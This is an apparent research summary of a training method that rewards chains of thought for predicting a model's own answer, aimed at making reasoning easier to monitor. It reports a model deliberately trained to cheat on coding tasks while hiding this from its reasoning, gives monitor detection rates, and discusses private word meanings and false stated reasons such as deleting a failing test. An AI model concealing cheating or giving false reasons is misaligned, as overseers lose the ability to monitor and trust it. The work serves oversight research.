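The method rewards chains that help to predict the model's own answer. For each prompt, the model produces several chains, each with an answer. The reward for a chain is:

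reward = [ln P(answer after its own chain) − ln(average P(answer after each chain))] / answer length in tokens

If an answer has a probability of 0.80 after its own chain and 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50 after three others, the average is 0.40 and the reward before dividing by length is ln(0.80 / 0.40) = 0.69. If the answer were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be 0, because the chain would not help predict the answer. "Tidy up the test folder" would get a small reward because it could come before many different actions, and "I'll delete the test" would get a larger one.

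Two further rules limit this training. The first gives no extra reward for improving chains that are already among the most informative for their prompt, which concentrates the training on the least informative ones. The second penalizes the model if the answers that follow a given chain change too much. Without this penalty, the model could raise its reward by giving ordinary words a private meaning, which would make the chain informative only to the model.

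The clearest measurement comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that the researchers trained to cheat on programming tasks without revealing this in its chain of thought. They then applied their method and ran a fixed monitor on the model's chains of thought.

| Training | Cheating solutions caught | Other solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None after the model learned to conceal | 1.4% | 2.9% |
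| New method without the penalty for changed answers | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Full method | 37.4% | 3.9% |

If 100 out of 1,000 solutions were cheats, the monitor would catch one before the training and raise 26 false alarms. After the training, it would catch 37 and raise 35 false alarms, still missing nearly two-thirds of the cheats. Rewarding longer chains raised detection only to 3.9%, so extra length doesn't explain the gain. Some of the gain may come from a change in behaviour, because the training can lead a model either to admit a strategy or to switch to a different one.

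In another test, the researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter chains, which made them somewhat less clear and complete, according to a language-model judge. On one set of science questions, the method recovered 56.3% of the lost quality and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 23.6% of the lost quality.

The training made unsafe answers easier to predict, with both text monitors and probes, in models whose chains of thought nobody had tampered with, so this result is the most relevant to step monitoring.

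But a chain of thought can predict an answer without explaining it. "This test is out of date, so I'll delete it" predicts the deletion perfectly and would earn a high reward, even if the real reason was that the test kept failing. The method is therefore better suited to chains that leave out what the model is about to do than to chains that give a false reason for it. It is also unclear how well the method would work on a model like GPT-6 Astra, which can do much more reasoning without writing it down than the models in these experiments probably could.
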